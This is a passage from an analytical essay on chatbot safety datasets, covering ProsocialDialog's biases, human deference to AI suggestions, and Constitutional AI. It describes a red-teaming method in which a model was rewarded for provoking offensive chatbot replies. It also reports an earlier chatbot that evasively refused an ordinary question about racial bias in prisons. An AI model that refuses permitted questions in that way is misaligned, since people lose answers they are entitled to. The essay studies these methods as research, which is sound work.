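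Judges preferred the replies written with a rule two to three times as often as those written without one, both for prosociality and overall. The same was true for Instruct GPT-3. At least on remarks of this kind, adding a one-sentence rule from Canary brought the original GPT-3 level with Instruct GPT-3 overall and put it ahead on prosociality, although OpenAI had given Instruct GPT-3 a great deal of extra training.

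Canary had already flagged the 600 examples, so the test measured how useful its rules were but not how often it failed to flag a problem. The plain prompt was also a weak baseline, since it contained no hint that speaker 2 should object to anything. Some of the improvement may come from the words "gently explain" and not from the rule that followed them. A prompt asking GPT-3 to object gently, with no rule, would have been a better control.

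## Biases left by the drafting model, the seeds and the reviewers

A chatbot trained on ProsocialDialog picks up the dataset's biases along with its good advice. Some of these biases could have come from GPT-3, which wrote most of the troubled speaker's lines, and some from the seeds, which determined what that speaker had done wrong. The candidate rules that crowdworkers saw before answering, and the crowdworkers' own views, may have added more. Researchers have measured aspects of each source, but nearly always in other data, and nobody seems to have published an audit of ProsocialDialog itself.

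Such an audit would not be hard. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes one of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which consists of conversations between crowdworkers and a model. The researchers counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in each of its two portions. "American", "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful portion, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless portion, where crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers. Training on that data exposes a model to the word "Muslim" mostly in conversations that call for caution.

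ProsocialDialog probably has the same slant. A fifth of its dialogues open with a prejudiced post about some group, and most of the others are on topics that don't call for mentioning one. The team asked workers not to treat a mention of religion or ethnicity as a warning sign, but a model can still learn the association if religion mostly comes up in hostile remarks.

### A speaker designed to be in the wrong

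Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write a problematic speaker, and a model asked for a bad person may well produce a caricature. Real people who have done something wrong usually have excuses, some of them fair. Nobody has compared GPT-3's speakers with real ones, though about 12,000 dialogues would allow it, because each opens with a real post and GPT-3 continues in the same voice.

Speaker 1 may also give in too easily, like the fire-alarm prankster who dropped the idea at the first objection. The published totals give an upper limit on how often this happens. Speaker 1 makes 165,681 remarks, of which 58,137 are opening remarks, so about 107,500 come later. Workers were supposed to label concessions Casual, and a majority chose that label for 31% of all the remarks, or about 51,000. If all of those came after the opening, they would make up 48% of the later remarks. The true share of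 concessions must be lower, because the Casual remarks also include polite disagreement and harmless opening remarks.

So in at least half of the later remarks, the speaker doesn't give in to the rebuke. That doesn't tell us whether GPT-3's speakers give in more readily than people do, but there is some reason to suspect it. When Liu and colleagues built WANLI, GPT-3 often failed to write a contradiction on request, and a model with that weakness would tend to write speakers who accept a rebuke.

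The length of the dialogues is a more certain limitation. They stop after six utterances, the last by the guiding speaker, so a chatbot trained on them gets no example of how to respond when someone rejects the second piece of advice.

### GPT-3's associations about Muslims

GPT-3 has a well-documented bias against Muslims. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the model the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", the rate fell to about 15%, and it was well below 66% for every other religious group they tested.

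A completion counted as violent if it contained any item from a list of words, "in part or whole". Taken literally, that rule would catch "taxi", because "ax" is on the list, and a shot of vodka. But such errors should affect all religions about equally, so they can't explain a gap of 50 points. The weapons and settings also varied from one completion to the next, so GPT-3 was not repeating a few memorised headlines.

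In a second test, GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", it gave "money" 5% of the time. No other stereotype about any of the six groups was as frequent as the one about Muslims.

When Abid and colleagues put a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the opening, violent completions fell from 66% to 46% on average over 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% for the six that worked best. "Calm" hardly helped, and the adjectives that did, such as "luxurious", seem to have worked by changing the subject of the stories to money. The 66% figure therefore applies to one short prompt and can't be assumed for the longer prompts behind ProsocialDialog.

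Instruct GPT-3, a later version of the model, produced less toxic text, but *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) notes that general tests of bias showed no major improvement. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, tried twice to replicate the 2021 result on that model and found few violent completions and only a weak bias. When they replaced the name of the religion with common first names associated with it, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. In ChatGPT the bias was many times stronger with either kind of prompt. An audit of ProsocialDialog that searched only for the word "Muslim" could therefore miss some of this bias.

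How much of this bias reached the dialogues can only be inferred. The seed names the target of the prejudice, so GPT-3 could not skew the collection towards Muslims as GPT-2 had skewed the counter-narrative data. It could only affect what the prejudiced speaker said next. If that speaker brings up terrorism when questioned about Muslims, the line is realistic, and the crowdworker's reply is meant to object to it.

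The associations could do more damage in lines that nobody meant to be prejudiced. GPT-3 also drafted the guiding speaker's first question, and in the dialogues about theft, lying or threats it made up details about the people involved. If it gave the thieves one kind of name more often than another, a reviewer reading a single dialogue would have no reason to object. SynthBio's raters missed its Western bias in the same way.

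### Wrongs that people post online

The seeds determined which kinds of wrongdoing appear in the dialogues. Most came from Social Chemistry 101, which took more than half of its situations from two Reddit forums. People post on r/confessions about things they are willing to admit to strangers, and on r/amitheasshole about quarrels in which they hope to be right. Both forums probably contain more about trouble between friends, partners and relatives than about, say, an employer cheating its staff or an official taking a bribe, but this has not been counted. The seeds also describe what the people who wrote them did or plan to do, whereas a person talking to a chatbot may ask for help doing it.

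Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, measured whose judgments Social Chemistry 101 reflects. They chose 300 of its situations, using the corpus's own ratings of how controversial each was, and posted them on LabintheWild, a site where volunteers take part in online studies to learn about themselves. There, 612 people gave 11,294 judgments of how acceptable the actions were. For each group of volunteers, the team averaged the judgments of each situation and correlated the averages with the original labels. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

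| Where the volunteers had lived longest | Judgments | Correlation with Social Chemistry 101 |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 |
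| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 |

The correlation was also higher for White volunteers (0.73) than for Black volunteers (0.61), and higher for people with a college education (0.74) than for those who had not reached high school (0.56). Some disagreements concerned topics that come up often in ProsocialDialog. For example, on average, women judged "Telling a woman what to do" bad and men judged it okay.

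Part of the spread in the table is an artefact of group size. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 judgments per situation and those from Latin America fewer than one. Averaging many opinions reduces the effect of personal quirks, so the smaller groups would show lower correlations even if they agreed with the corpus just as well. Group size can't be the whole explanation, since the Baltic group was the smallest and had the third-highest correlation. The high correlation for Confucian countries also doesn't fit the idea that the corpus reflects only Western views.

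It is less clear whether the skew carried over into ProsocialDialog. Kim and colleagues kept mainly situations in which Social Chemistry 101 recorded social pressure against the action, and people from different countries may agree more about those than about the disputed cases Santy and colleagues had in mind. But the skewed corpus supplied most of the seeds, and it was also used to train the model that proposed rules for the seeds from ETHICS.

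The dataset has since been used well beyond North America. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to build safety classifiers for many languages. The organisers used GPT-4o-mini to translate three English datasets into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. More than half of the training utterances came from ProsocialDialog, and its replies keep the same norms in translation.

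The contest's results are consistent with that worry but don't prove it. On translated tests of ordinary safety, the best entry scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a test built from the customs and laws of 50 countries, the highest score was 0.51. But that score came from the organisers' own baseline, an existing safety model, so its failure can't be attributed to ProsocialDialog. The labels on that test also came largely from GPT-4o, and one person checked them.

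### The pull of a suggested rule

For the 17% of dialogues with seeds from ETHICS, a model wrote all the candidate rules that crowdworkers saw. Recent experiments suggest that people defer to such suggestions a good deal, though how much depends on the procedure.

The strongest effect comes from the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues on labelling quotes from community discussions. Five workers labelled each quote. Without suggestions, a majority of them chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When workers could see GPT-4's labels, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so the suggestions also increased agreement among workers, which could be mistaken for reliability.

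In discussions about health and vaccines in New York, unaided workers found 4 quotes in which people based their decision on data, while workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19. GPT-4 also looked much more accurate when the researchers graded it against labels that it had influenced: its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

People defer more to AI suggestions when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure as well as flag an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Paying a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. The result is more troubling for moral rules, because workers can't look up a right answer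 as they could in this task.

In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (November 2026), five reviewers checked possible faults that a model had flagged in 120 generated video ads. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product shown, but only 46% of such findings were right when the researchers compared them with labels that people had made without seeing the model's. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty when the findings were hidden. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust, because the main round had no independent labels.

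People defer less to a model when they record their own judgment first. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), researchers labelled posts on their own and then saw a model's labels. They changed about 16% of their decisions and still disagreed with the model on about half. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an algorithm's answer. They switched on about 33% of the trials in which it disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. The two percentages have different bases, since the 16% also counts labels the model agreed with, but both are far below the deference that Schroeder and colleagues saw.

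*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that adopted this order as a rule, so annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own. The project still benefited from the model, which had caught several examples that people had overlooked. *ProsocialDialog* could have done the same by asking workers to write a rule first and showing them the candidates afterwards.

Experiments on writing more closely match what the workers did, and they support the same conclusion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, studied people who wrote with help from GPT-3. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, more than 1,500 participants wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it,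 and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved in the direction of the assistant's bias. Scientific American reported that most participants did not notice the bias, and that warning them about it beforehand or afterwards made no difference.

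These assistants completed the writers' own sentences, which GPT-3 did not do for ProsocialDialog's workers. Most of the machine text the workers read came from the speaker they were meant to oppose. The candidate rules are more likely to have influenced them, but the dataset's figures suggest that this effect was limited. Workers wrote a new rule about 60% of the time. If they picked candidates equally often whatever the seed, only about 7% of the rules in use (40% of 17%) came straight from the model. Workers may also have borrowed a candidate's tone or topic when they wrote a new rule, but nobody has measured that.

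### The 212 crowdworkers

All 212 workers lived in the United States or Canada; 73% were White and 62% leaned liberal. Kim and colleagues describe this as a limitation, but they did not measure how it affected the dataset. Santy and colleagues report that datasets tend to align most closely with the views of people like their original annotators, so it would be surprising if ProsocialDialog were an exception.

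Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter more than their demographics for catching GPT-3's mistakes. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, these attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics found more errors than people who liked automation. A more varied group of workers might bring a wider range of norms to the replies without being better at spotting bad drafts.

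### Advice to a speaker whose family had rejected them

In one of the published dialogues, one speaker's family has rejected them after an abortion, and the guiding speaker urges them to reconcile. A crowdworker wrote that advice, so the fault has little to do with GPT-3.

The advice is questionable because it makes the person who was rejected responsible for repairing the relationship. Reconciliation might be good for this speaker or might expose them to more of the same treatment, and six utterances are hardly enough to tell which. Taking the speaker's side or asking what they wanted would have been safer.

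The procedure made it easy for workers to tell a wronged speaker to change. It treats speaker 1 as the one at fault, and its instructions ask the worker to suggest better behaviour and explain what good would come of it. When somebody else has behaved badly, the worker has only the injured person to advise. In one example from the instructions, the speaker won't talk to their family and the reply proposes dinner with a parent. Workers could answer as they liked if they saw nothing wrong in the conversation, but a worker who reads "I don't speak to my family" as a problem to be solved won't use that freedom.

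Rules of thumb add to the difficulty because, as Gupta and colleagues found, they generally don't specify when they stop applying. Most people would accept, for example, that one should try to get along with one's family, but the rule doesn't include its exceptions. The later checks were unlikely to catch bad advice of this kind, since reviewers were looking for inappropriate guidance and advice to make peace sounds kind.

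A general preference for harmony explains this advice better than the workers' politics does, since a mostly liberal group might have been expected to sympathise with someone whose family had cast them out over an abortion. An instruction to be gentle and constructive would encourage that preference in workers of any politics. One dialogue can't show how common such advice is, but it does show that replacing GPT-3 with a better drafting model would leave some of the dataset's faults in place.

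### Publishing the votes and mixing in other data

Kim and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and as remedies they publish the safety votes and advise training on other conversations as well.

The votes let developers adjust the safety labels, for example by requiring two votes instead of one for Needs Intervention. Users can also see when workers disagreed about a remark. But the published fields contain no worker identifiers or demographic details, so users can't find out whether liberal and conservative workers, or Americans and Canadians, regularly disagree. If all the workers share an assumption, their votes will be unanimous and won't reveal the bias.

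The votes also cover only speaker 1's remarks. The guiding replies have no published ratings, so nothing in the data marks the advice to reconcile with the family as doubtful.

Mixing everyday conversation into the training data mainly corrects the ratio of harmless to problematic talk. A chatbot trained on plenty of harmless talk should be less inclined to treat each user as a wrongdoer. If that talk mentions Muslims or gay people in passing, it should also weaken the link between those words and problematic content. The added conversation can't change what the chatbot learns to say when it objects, because the objections still come from ProsocialDialog.

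The release also labels each dialogue with the corpus its seed came from, and divides the ETHICS seeds into Reddit posts and scenarios written by crowdworkers. These labels get less attention than the release's other two features but may be more useful against bias, because a developer can count identity terms separately for each corpus, or train a model with and without one of them and compare the results. However, dropping the dialogues seeded with posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus would remove a fifth of the dataset, including most of its examples of how to answer prejudice.

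## 2022: models take over the judging and revising

Human reviewers were expensive and had left some faults in ProsocialDialog. In 2022 several teams handed some of the reviewers' work to models, which judged replies, found their flaws and rewrote them. Models had already done some judging in 2020, when Tekiroğlu and colleagues filtered some of GPT-2's counter-narratives with a classifier trained on people's scores.

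### A model writes the test questions

In red teaming, developers try to provoke a chatbot to find its faults. Xu, Ju and colleagues had paid crowdworkers to do this. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model instead, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*.

The chatbot being tested was built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote questions by continuing a list headed "List of questions to ask someone", and the chatbot answered each one. A much smaller version of Gopher then judged whether each answer was offensive. It had learned from Xu, Ju and colleagues' provocation data, so its standards came from crowdworkers.

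The first half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The team used the successful questions to get more of them. In one method, they put five earlier questions in the prompt as examples, and picked each with a probability proportional to

e^(r/T)

where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive, and T is 0.1. A question with an r of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with an r of 0.1.

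Another method used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model. The model was rewarded when the chatbot's reply was offensive and penalized for drifting from its original way of writing. With the lowest penalty, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a higher penalty, the questions were about as varied and provocative as the crowdworkers'.

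The model and the crowdworkers exposed different faults. The crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the model's first half a million questions. The team also listed the 100 phrases that most often made the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 of them never appear in the crowdworkers' data. Innocent questions matter because most users ask them, and a crowdworker paid to provoke a chatbot has little reason to try them.

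The count of 18,444 is uncertain because offensive replies were rare, so even a good judge would wrongly flag many harmless ones. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies would produce nearly 10,000 false flags from half a million questions. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check the flagged replies. They also warn that a judge can miss whole types of harm, which is the worse error because no one looks at the replies the judge passes.

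This pipeline found bad replies but did not write better ones. Perez and colleagues noticed that the chatbot went along with questions that had an unethical premise, and proposed training it on more examples of speakers who reject a premise. ProsocialDialog supplied such examples three months later, and crowdworkers wrote most of them.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

A reviewer can't tell from a verdict of "offensive" what needs fixing. In June 2022, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to write criticism in ordinary sentences. The models summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and then criticised the summary, a task unrelated to hate speech. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model wrote in its critique that the setting was a video game.

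People supplied the training examples by writing summaries, criticising the models' summaries, rating the models' critiques and writing improved summaries. The team trained one model on all the tasks at once, so the knowledge it used to write a summary was also available for writing the critique.

In the main experiment, evaluators listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws.

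That figure could simply mean that people accept whatever a model suggests, as the crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment did. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without, so the extra criticism was about as sound as the rest.

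The experiment favoured the model by using long passages, which the team chose to get a larger effect, and by telling evaluators to read only as much as they needed. Someone who had read all of a short text would probably gain less from the model's help. Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws.

The team also had the models rewrite their own summaries, and only the large models improved them. Critiques led to better rewrites only when the team generated several and kept the one the model rated most helpful. Generating several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best worked at least as well.

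Two months earlier, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had divided the work the other way in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. A person wrote the feedback, and the model produced several rewrites. A scoring function picked the rewrite that best followed the feedback, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen rewrites.

One of their tests helps explain why models did not take over revision sooner. They asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to remove the offensive words from a sentence. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the smallest, with about 350 million, succeeded 1.0% of the time. The GPT-2 model that drafted the counter-narratives in 2020 had 345 million parameters, so although it was a different model, it probably could not have corrected its own drafts either.

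### Constitutional AI: critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic combined these tasks in one method. They trained a chatbot to avoid harm using a list of written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels identifying harmful replies.

The first stage is critique and revision, in which a model criticises its own answer against a written principle and then rewrites it:

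1. The team starts with a model that human feedback has trained to be helpful and nothing else, so it will usually assist with a harmful request.
2. It receives a provocation. In the paper's example, someone wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
3. The team draws one of 16 principles at random and asks for a critique. One principle asks the model to identify ways in which its last response was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model answers that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
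4. The team asks for a rewrite that removes the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking and explains why.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run four times for each provocation, with a new draw each time.
6. The team fine-tunes a fresh model on the provocations paired with the rewritten replies, and mixes in the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt fixed this.

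The process produced four revised replies to each of the team's 182,831 provocations, or about 731,000 in total. That is nearly seven times the number of guiding replies crowdworkers wrote for ProsocialDialog. The method has no step in which a person reads the revised replies.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little or made odd changes. In one published example, which began with a question about stealing from a grocery store, the first rewrite condemned theft and suggested food banks. In the second critique, the model found nothing to fix. In the third, it asked for a statement that theft is illegal, which the reply already contained. In the fourth, it objected that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, and the final reply no longer mentioned the law. One of the 16 principles concerns suitability for children, and because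 principles are drawn at random, it can be applied to an adult's question.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was needed by having the model rewrite its answer without one. They scored the results with a model trained on human judgments of harm. Critiques helped small models but made barely any difference for large ones, and they were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The team kept them partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. That reason is weak if the critiques are often wrong, since a false criticism doesn't explain why the rewrite was better. Their other reason, that critiques may help a model identify subtler harms, is more plausible, but they didn't test it.

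The number of principles made no significant difference to the harm scores either. Together, these results suggest that most of the improvement came from telling a capable model to make its answer less harmful. The model already had a working idea of harm, and the principles mainly prompted it to use that idea.

### Constitutional AI: preference labels from a model

In the second stage, a model rather than a person chooses the better of two replies. Researchers call these judgments AI feedback.

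The chatbot from the first stage writes two replies to each provocation. A judging model then reads the conversation, both replies and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. One of these asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge has only to answer A or B, and the team records how probable it considers each answer:

label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

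A label of 0.7 means that the judge gave A a probability of 70%. Training with these graded labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its labels were close to 0 or 1 every time, and the chatbot learned to give extreme replies. Restricting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 corrected this.

The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human ones about helpfulness and used them to train a preference model, which scores replies. They then trained the chatbot to write replies that score highly, the same way they would have with human feedback.

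Bai and colleagues had some evidence that a model could judge replies. On 438 pairs of replies that the researchers had ranked themselves, large models that reasoned step by step were nearly as accurate as a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Crowdworkers tested the chatbots by chatting with pairs of them and choosing the better replies. After the first stage, the chatbot was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. After the second stage, it was less harmful than both and lost little helpfulness. The first stage, in which a model learns from examples of good replies, most resembles ProsocialDialog, and it was not enough to beat human feedback. The further gain came from comparing replies in the second stage. ProsocialDialog has no such comparisons, because its votes concern the troubled speaker's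 remarks.

The new chatbot also rarely dodged a question. When someone asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the model trained with human feedback wrote "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content", while the new one discussed racial bias in the justice system. The older model had the same fault as Microsoft's Zo, but it learned to dodge questions because human judges had rewarded evasive answers as harmless.

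The comparison is less fair than it looks because the instructions to crowdworkers changed. When the human labels were collected, crowdworkers only had to say which reply was more harmful. In the final test, the team told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the model trained on human labels was tested against a standard its labellers had never been given. Some of its deficit must reflect this change, and new human labels under the new instructions would have shown how much.

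After too much training, the new chatbot became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", even when asked whether white people are superior. Similar repetition appeared in the counter-narratives, where "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion" kept passing review, and in Perez and colleagues' questions about being invisible. In all three cases a model learned from text that a judge had approved, and wording that reliably wins approval spreads quickly whether the judge is a person or a model.

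The claim to have used no human labels for harm is accurate, but people still did much of the other work. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a model wrote the other 140,335 by imitating examples. Crowdworkers also made all the comparisons about helpfulness, including those used to train the model that wrote the critiques, and more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the finished models. The researchers wrote the principles and the worked examples.

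### Who did what, from 2020 to 2022

For *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers do by hand much of what the Anthropic model did. The researchers fed questions from a Reddit forum to three chatbots. Crowdworkers read each answer, wrote a rule of thumb about it, noted whether the answer agreed with that rule, and then wrote a revised answer that did not break the rule. The corpus covers 38,000 answers, and Canary's developers used it as one starting point.

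In the table, "norm" means the standard a reply had to meet. The studies by Scheurer and Saunders did not concern harmful requests, but they are included because models took over the correcting and criticising.

| Pipeline | Harmful prompt | Norm | Reply | Correction | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tekiroğlu and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-2 | NGO operators' judgment | GPT-2 | NGO operators | The same operators |
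| Fanton and colleagues, 2021 | GPT-2 | NGO guidelines | GPT-2 | Three trained interns | The same interns |
| Bonaldi and colleagues, 2022 | Existing pairs, experts or models | NGO practice | Existing pairs, experts or models | Three trained interns | An NGO expert, on a sample |
| Perez and colleagues, February 2022 | Gopher | Crowdworkers' earlier labels | Gopher chatbot | None | A classifier |
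| Ziems and colleagues, April 2022 | Reddit users | A crowdworker's own rule | One of three chatbots | The same crowdworker | Other crowdworkers, on the rules only |
| Scheurer and colleagues, April 2022 | None | A person's written feedback | A model | The same model | A scoring function |
| Kim and colleagues, May 2022 | GPT-3 or a social media author | A rule that a crowdworker picks or writes | Crowdworkers, after a first question by GPT-3 | Another crowdworker | Three crowdworkers, then one more |
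| Saunders and colleagues, June 2022 | None | Evaluators' judgment | A model or a person | A model, in a separate test | People, with a model's critiques |
| Bai and colleagues, first stage, December 2022 | A model (77%) or crowdworkers (23%) | 16 principles by the researchers | The helpful model | The same model | None for individual replies |
| Bai and colleagues, second stage | The same provocations | 16 more principles | The first-stage chatbot, twice | None | A model picks the better reply |

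Models did not take over these tasks steadily. GPT-2 was already writing the replies in 2020, but two years later Kim and colleagues gave most of that work back to people. Writing harmful prompts was easy to hand over to models, perhaps because a clumsy hateful remark does less damage in a dataset than a clumsy reply to it. People supplied the norm in every row, but its form changed from an expert's unwritten judgment to a two-page list.

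### The fire-alarm remark, revised by a model

ProsocialDialog's fire-alarm dialogue makes the two methods easier to compare. In the illustration below, the principles come from Bai and colleagues' list, but the replies and critiques are invented and no model produced them.

The speaker wants to pull a fire alarm as a prank and cause a panic. A model trained only to be helpful might suggest pulling it at lunchtime, when the corridors are full. If the first principle drawn is about whether the reply encourages illegal or dangerous activity, the model writes in its critique that it helped plan a false alarm, which is often a crime, and that people could fall in the rush. Its rewrite advises against the prank for those reasons and because the fire engines might be needed elsewhere.

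Suppose the second principle is about whether the reply sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist would say. The model's critique is that its reply lectured the speaker and showed no interest in them. The next rewrite keeps the reasons, and adds a question about what the speaker hoped would happen and a suggestion for a joke that the victims would enjoy too. If the principle about young children had been drawn instead, the warning about the law might have disappeared, as it did from the grocery reply.

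In the crowdsourced dialogue, the arguments about the law, the fire department and ignored alarms came only after the speaker had given in. Critique and revision can put these arguments in one reply, because the model works on the same answer several times before anyone sees it. The invented replies are not evidence of quality.

Constitutional AI's first stage trains the chatbot on the remark and the rewritten reply, but not on the critique or the principle. ProsocialDialog includes the rule of thumb with the reply, so one version of Prost could learn to state a rule before answering. The dataset also includes what the speaker said next.

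### One reply by a person, or a model's second attempt

In ProsocialDialog, a guiding reply starts with one person's view of a situation. That person can contribute knowledge or a moral objection that no model had at the time, but can also misread the situation. One worker urged a speaker to reconcile with the family that had cast them out over an abortion. In Constitutional AI, the model can correct only what it recognises as a fault. In one sample published by Bai and colleagues, a user whose husband hits them wants to save the relationship. The chatbot calls the behaviour abuse, advises leaving and recommends a hotline. That is better advice than the crowdworker's, but violence is a much clearer case than a family quarrel, and the researchers chose which samples to publish.

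The rules of thumb are also much narrower than the principles. "It's wrong to pull a fire alarm when there's no fire" applies to almost no other case, so someone has to choose the right rule for each conversation. When Kim and colleagues added a rule to GPT-3's prompt, judges preferred replies with Canary's rule in 55.7% of comparisons and replies with an irrelevant or random rule in 28.4%. Bai and colleagues could draw their principles at random because nearly all of them suit nearly any provocation. But a principle against illegal advice works only if the model can identify a false alarm as illegal.

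Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is more transparent than tens of thousands of human labels, because no one can grasp the combined effect of so many labels. The same objection applies to ProsocialDialog's 160,000 rules. But a reader can look up the rule behind any reply in ProsocialDialog, while the list of principles explains little about why the model preferred one reply to another. Bai and colleagues also admit that they chose the principles ad hoc, and think a wider group of people should rewrite them.

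Liu and colleagues had warned in WANLI against taking people out of the process entirely. Bai and colleagues concede a related danger, that developers can more easily release a system people have not observed closely if training needs less human feedback.

### Is ProsocialDialog a precursor?

ProsocialDialog appeared seven months before Constitutional AI. Both teams wanted chatbots to object and explain instead of changing the subject, and both hoped to spare people some of the unpleasant work of writing provocations. ProsocialDialog can be called a precursor because it was earlier and similar, but the word usually also implies that the later work grew out of the earlier one, and nothing in the published record supports that.

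Constitutional AI's reference list does not include ProsocialDialog, WANLI, the Moral Integrity Corpus or any counter-narrative dataset. None of ProsocialDialog's eight authors worked on Constitutional AI. The closest personal link is Daniel Khashabi, who co-wrote ProsocialDialog and, with Jieyu Zhao and others, a 2021 study on whether language models understand ethical advice. Constitutional AI describes the methods of that study, and those of Scheurer and Saunders, as very similar to its own first stage. ProsocialDialog does not cite the 2021 study, so Khashabi is at most a personal link between the two papers.

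The two projects' reference lists share at least five works, including Perez and colleagues' red teaming, Xu, Ju and colleagues' safety recipes, and the paper that introduced step-by-step reasoning in prompts. Kim and colleagues liken this reasoning to writing a rule before a reply, and Bai and colleagues use it for their judge. Having read the same papers, the two teams could easily have arrived at similar designs.

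A missing citation is weak evidence by itself. Kim and colleagues don't cite WANLI either, although Yejin Choi co-wrote both papers and must have known about it. They also don't cite the counter-narrative datasets, even though Fanton and colleagues took prompts from the same collection of prejudiced posts that later supplied a fifth of ProsocialDialog's seeds. For Constitutional AI, however, there is positive evidence of a different origin.

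Bai and colleagues present their method as an extension of training with human feedback. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both Constitutional AI and the 2017 paper in which a simulated robot learned a backflip from human choices. Bai and colleagues also thank Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, for discussions. Ethan Perez, who led the red-teaming study and co-wrote the one on language feedback, also co-wrote Constitutional AI. The 2017 procedure is enough to explain the method's second stage, which follows the same steps with a model in place of the crowdworker.

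The first stage draws more on distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the output of another model, or its own output under better conditions. Critique and revision take several prompts to produce a good reply, and fine-tuning teaches the model to give such a reply at once. Anthropic had already used distillation to train earlier assistants to behave without a long prompt as they did with one.

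Self-training, in which a model learns from a selection of its own outputs, is another related method. Fanton and colleagues had used a version of it when they retrained GPT-2 on its own corrected drafts, but Bai and colleagues cite other examples. One is a 2022 method for turning feedback on a chatbot's bad replies into good ones. Jing Xu, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston helped develop it, and had also worked on the safety recipes for BlenderBot. Earlier research on safe chatbots therefore has a documented link to Constitutional AI, but through Meta's chatbots, not ProsocialDialog.

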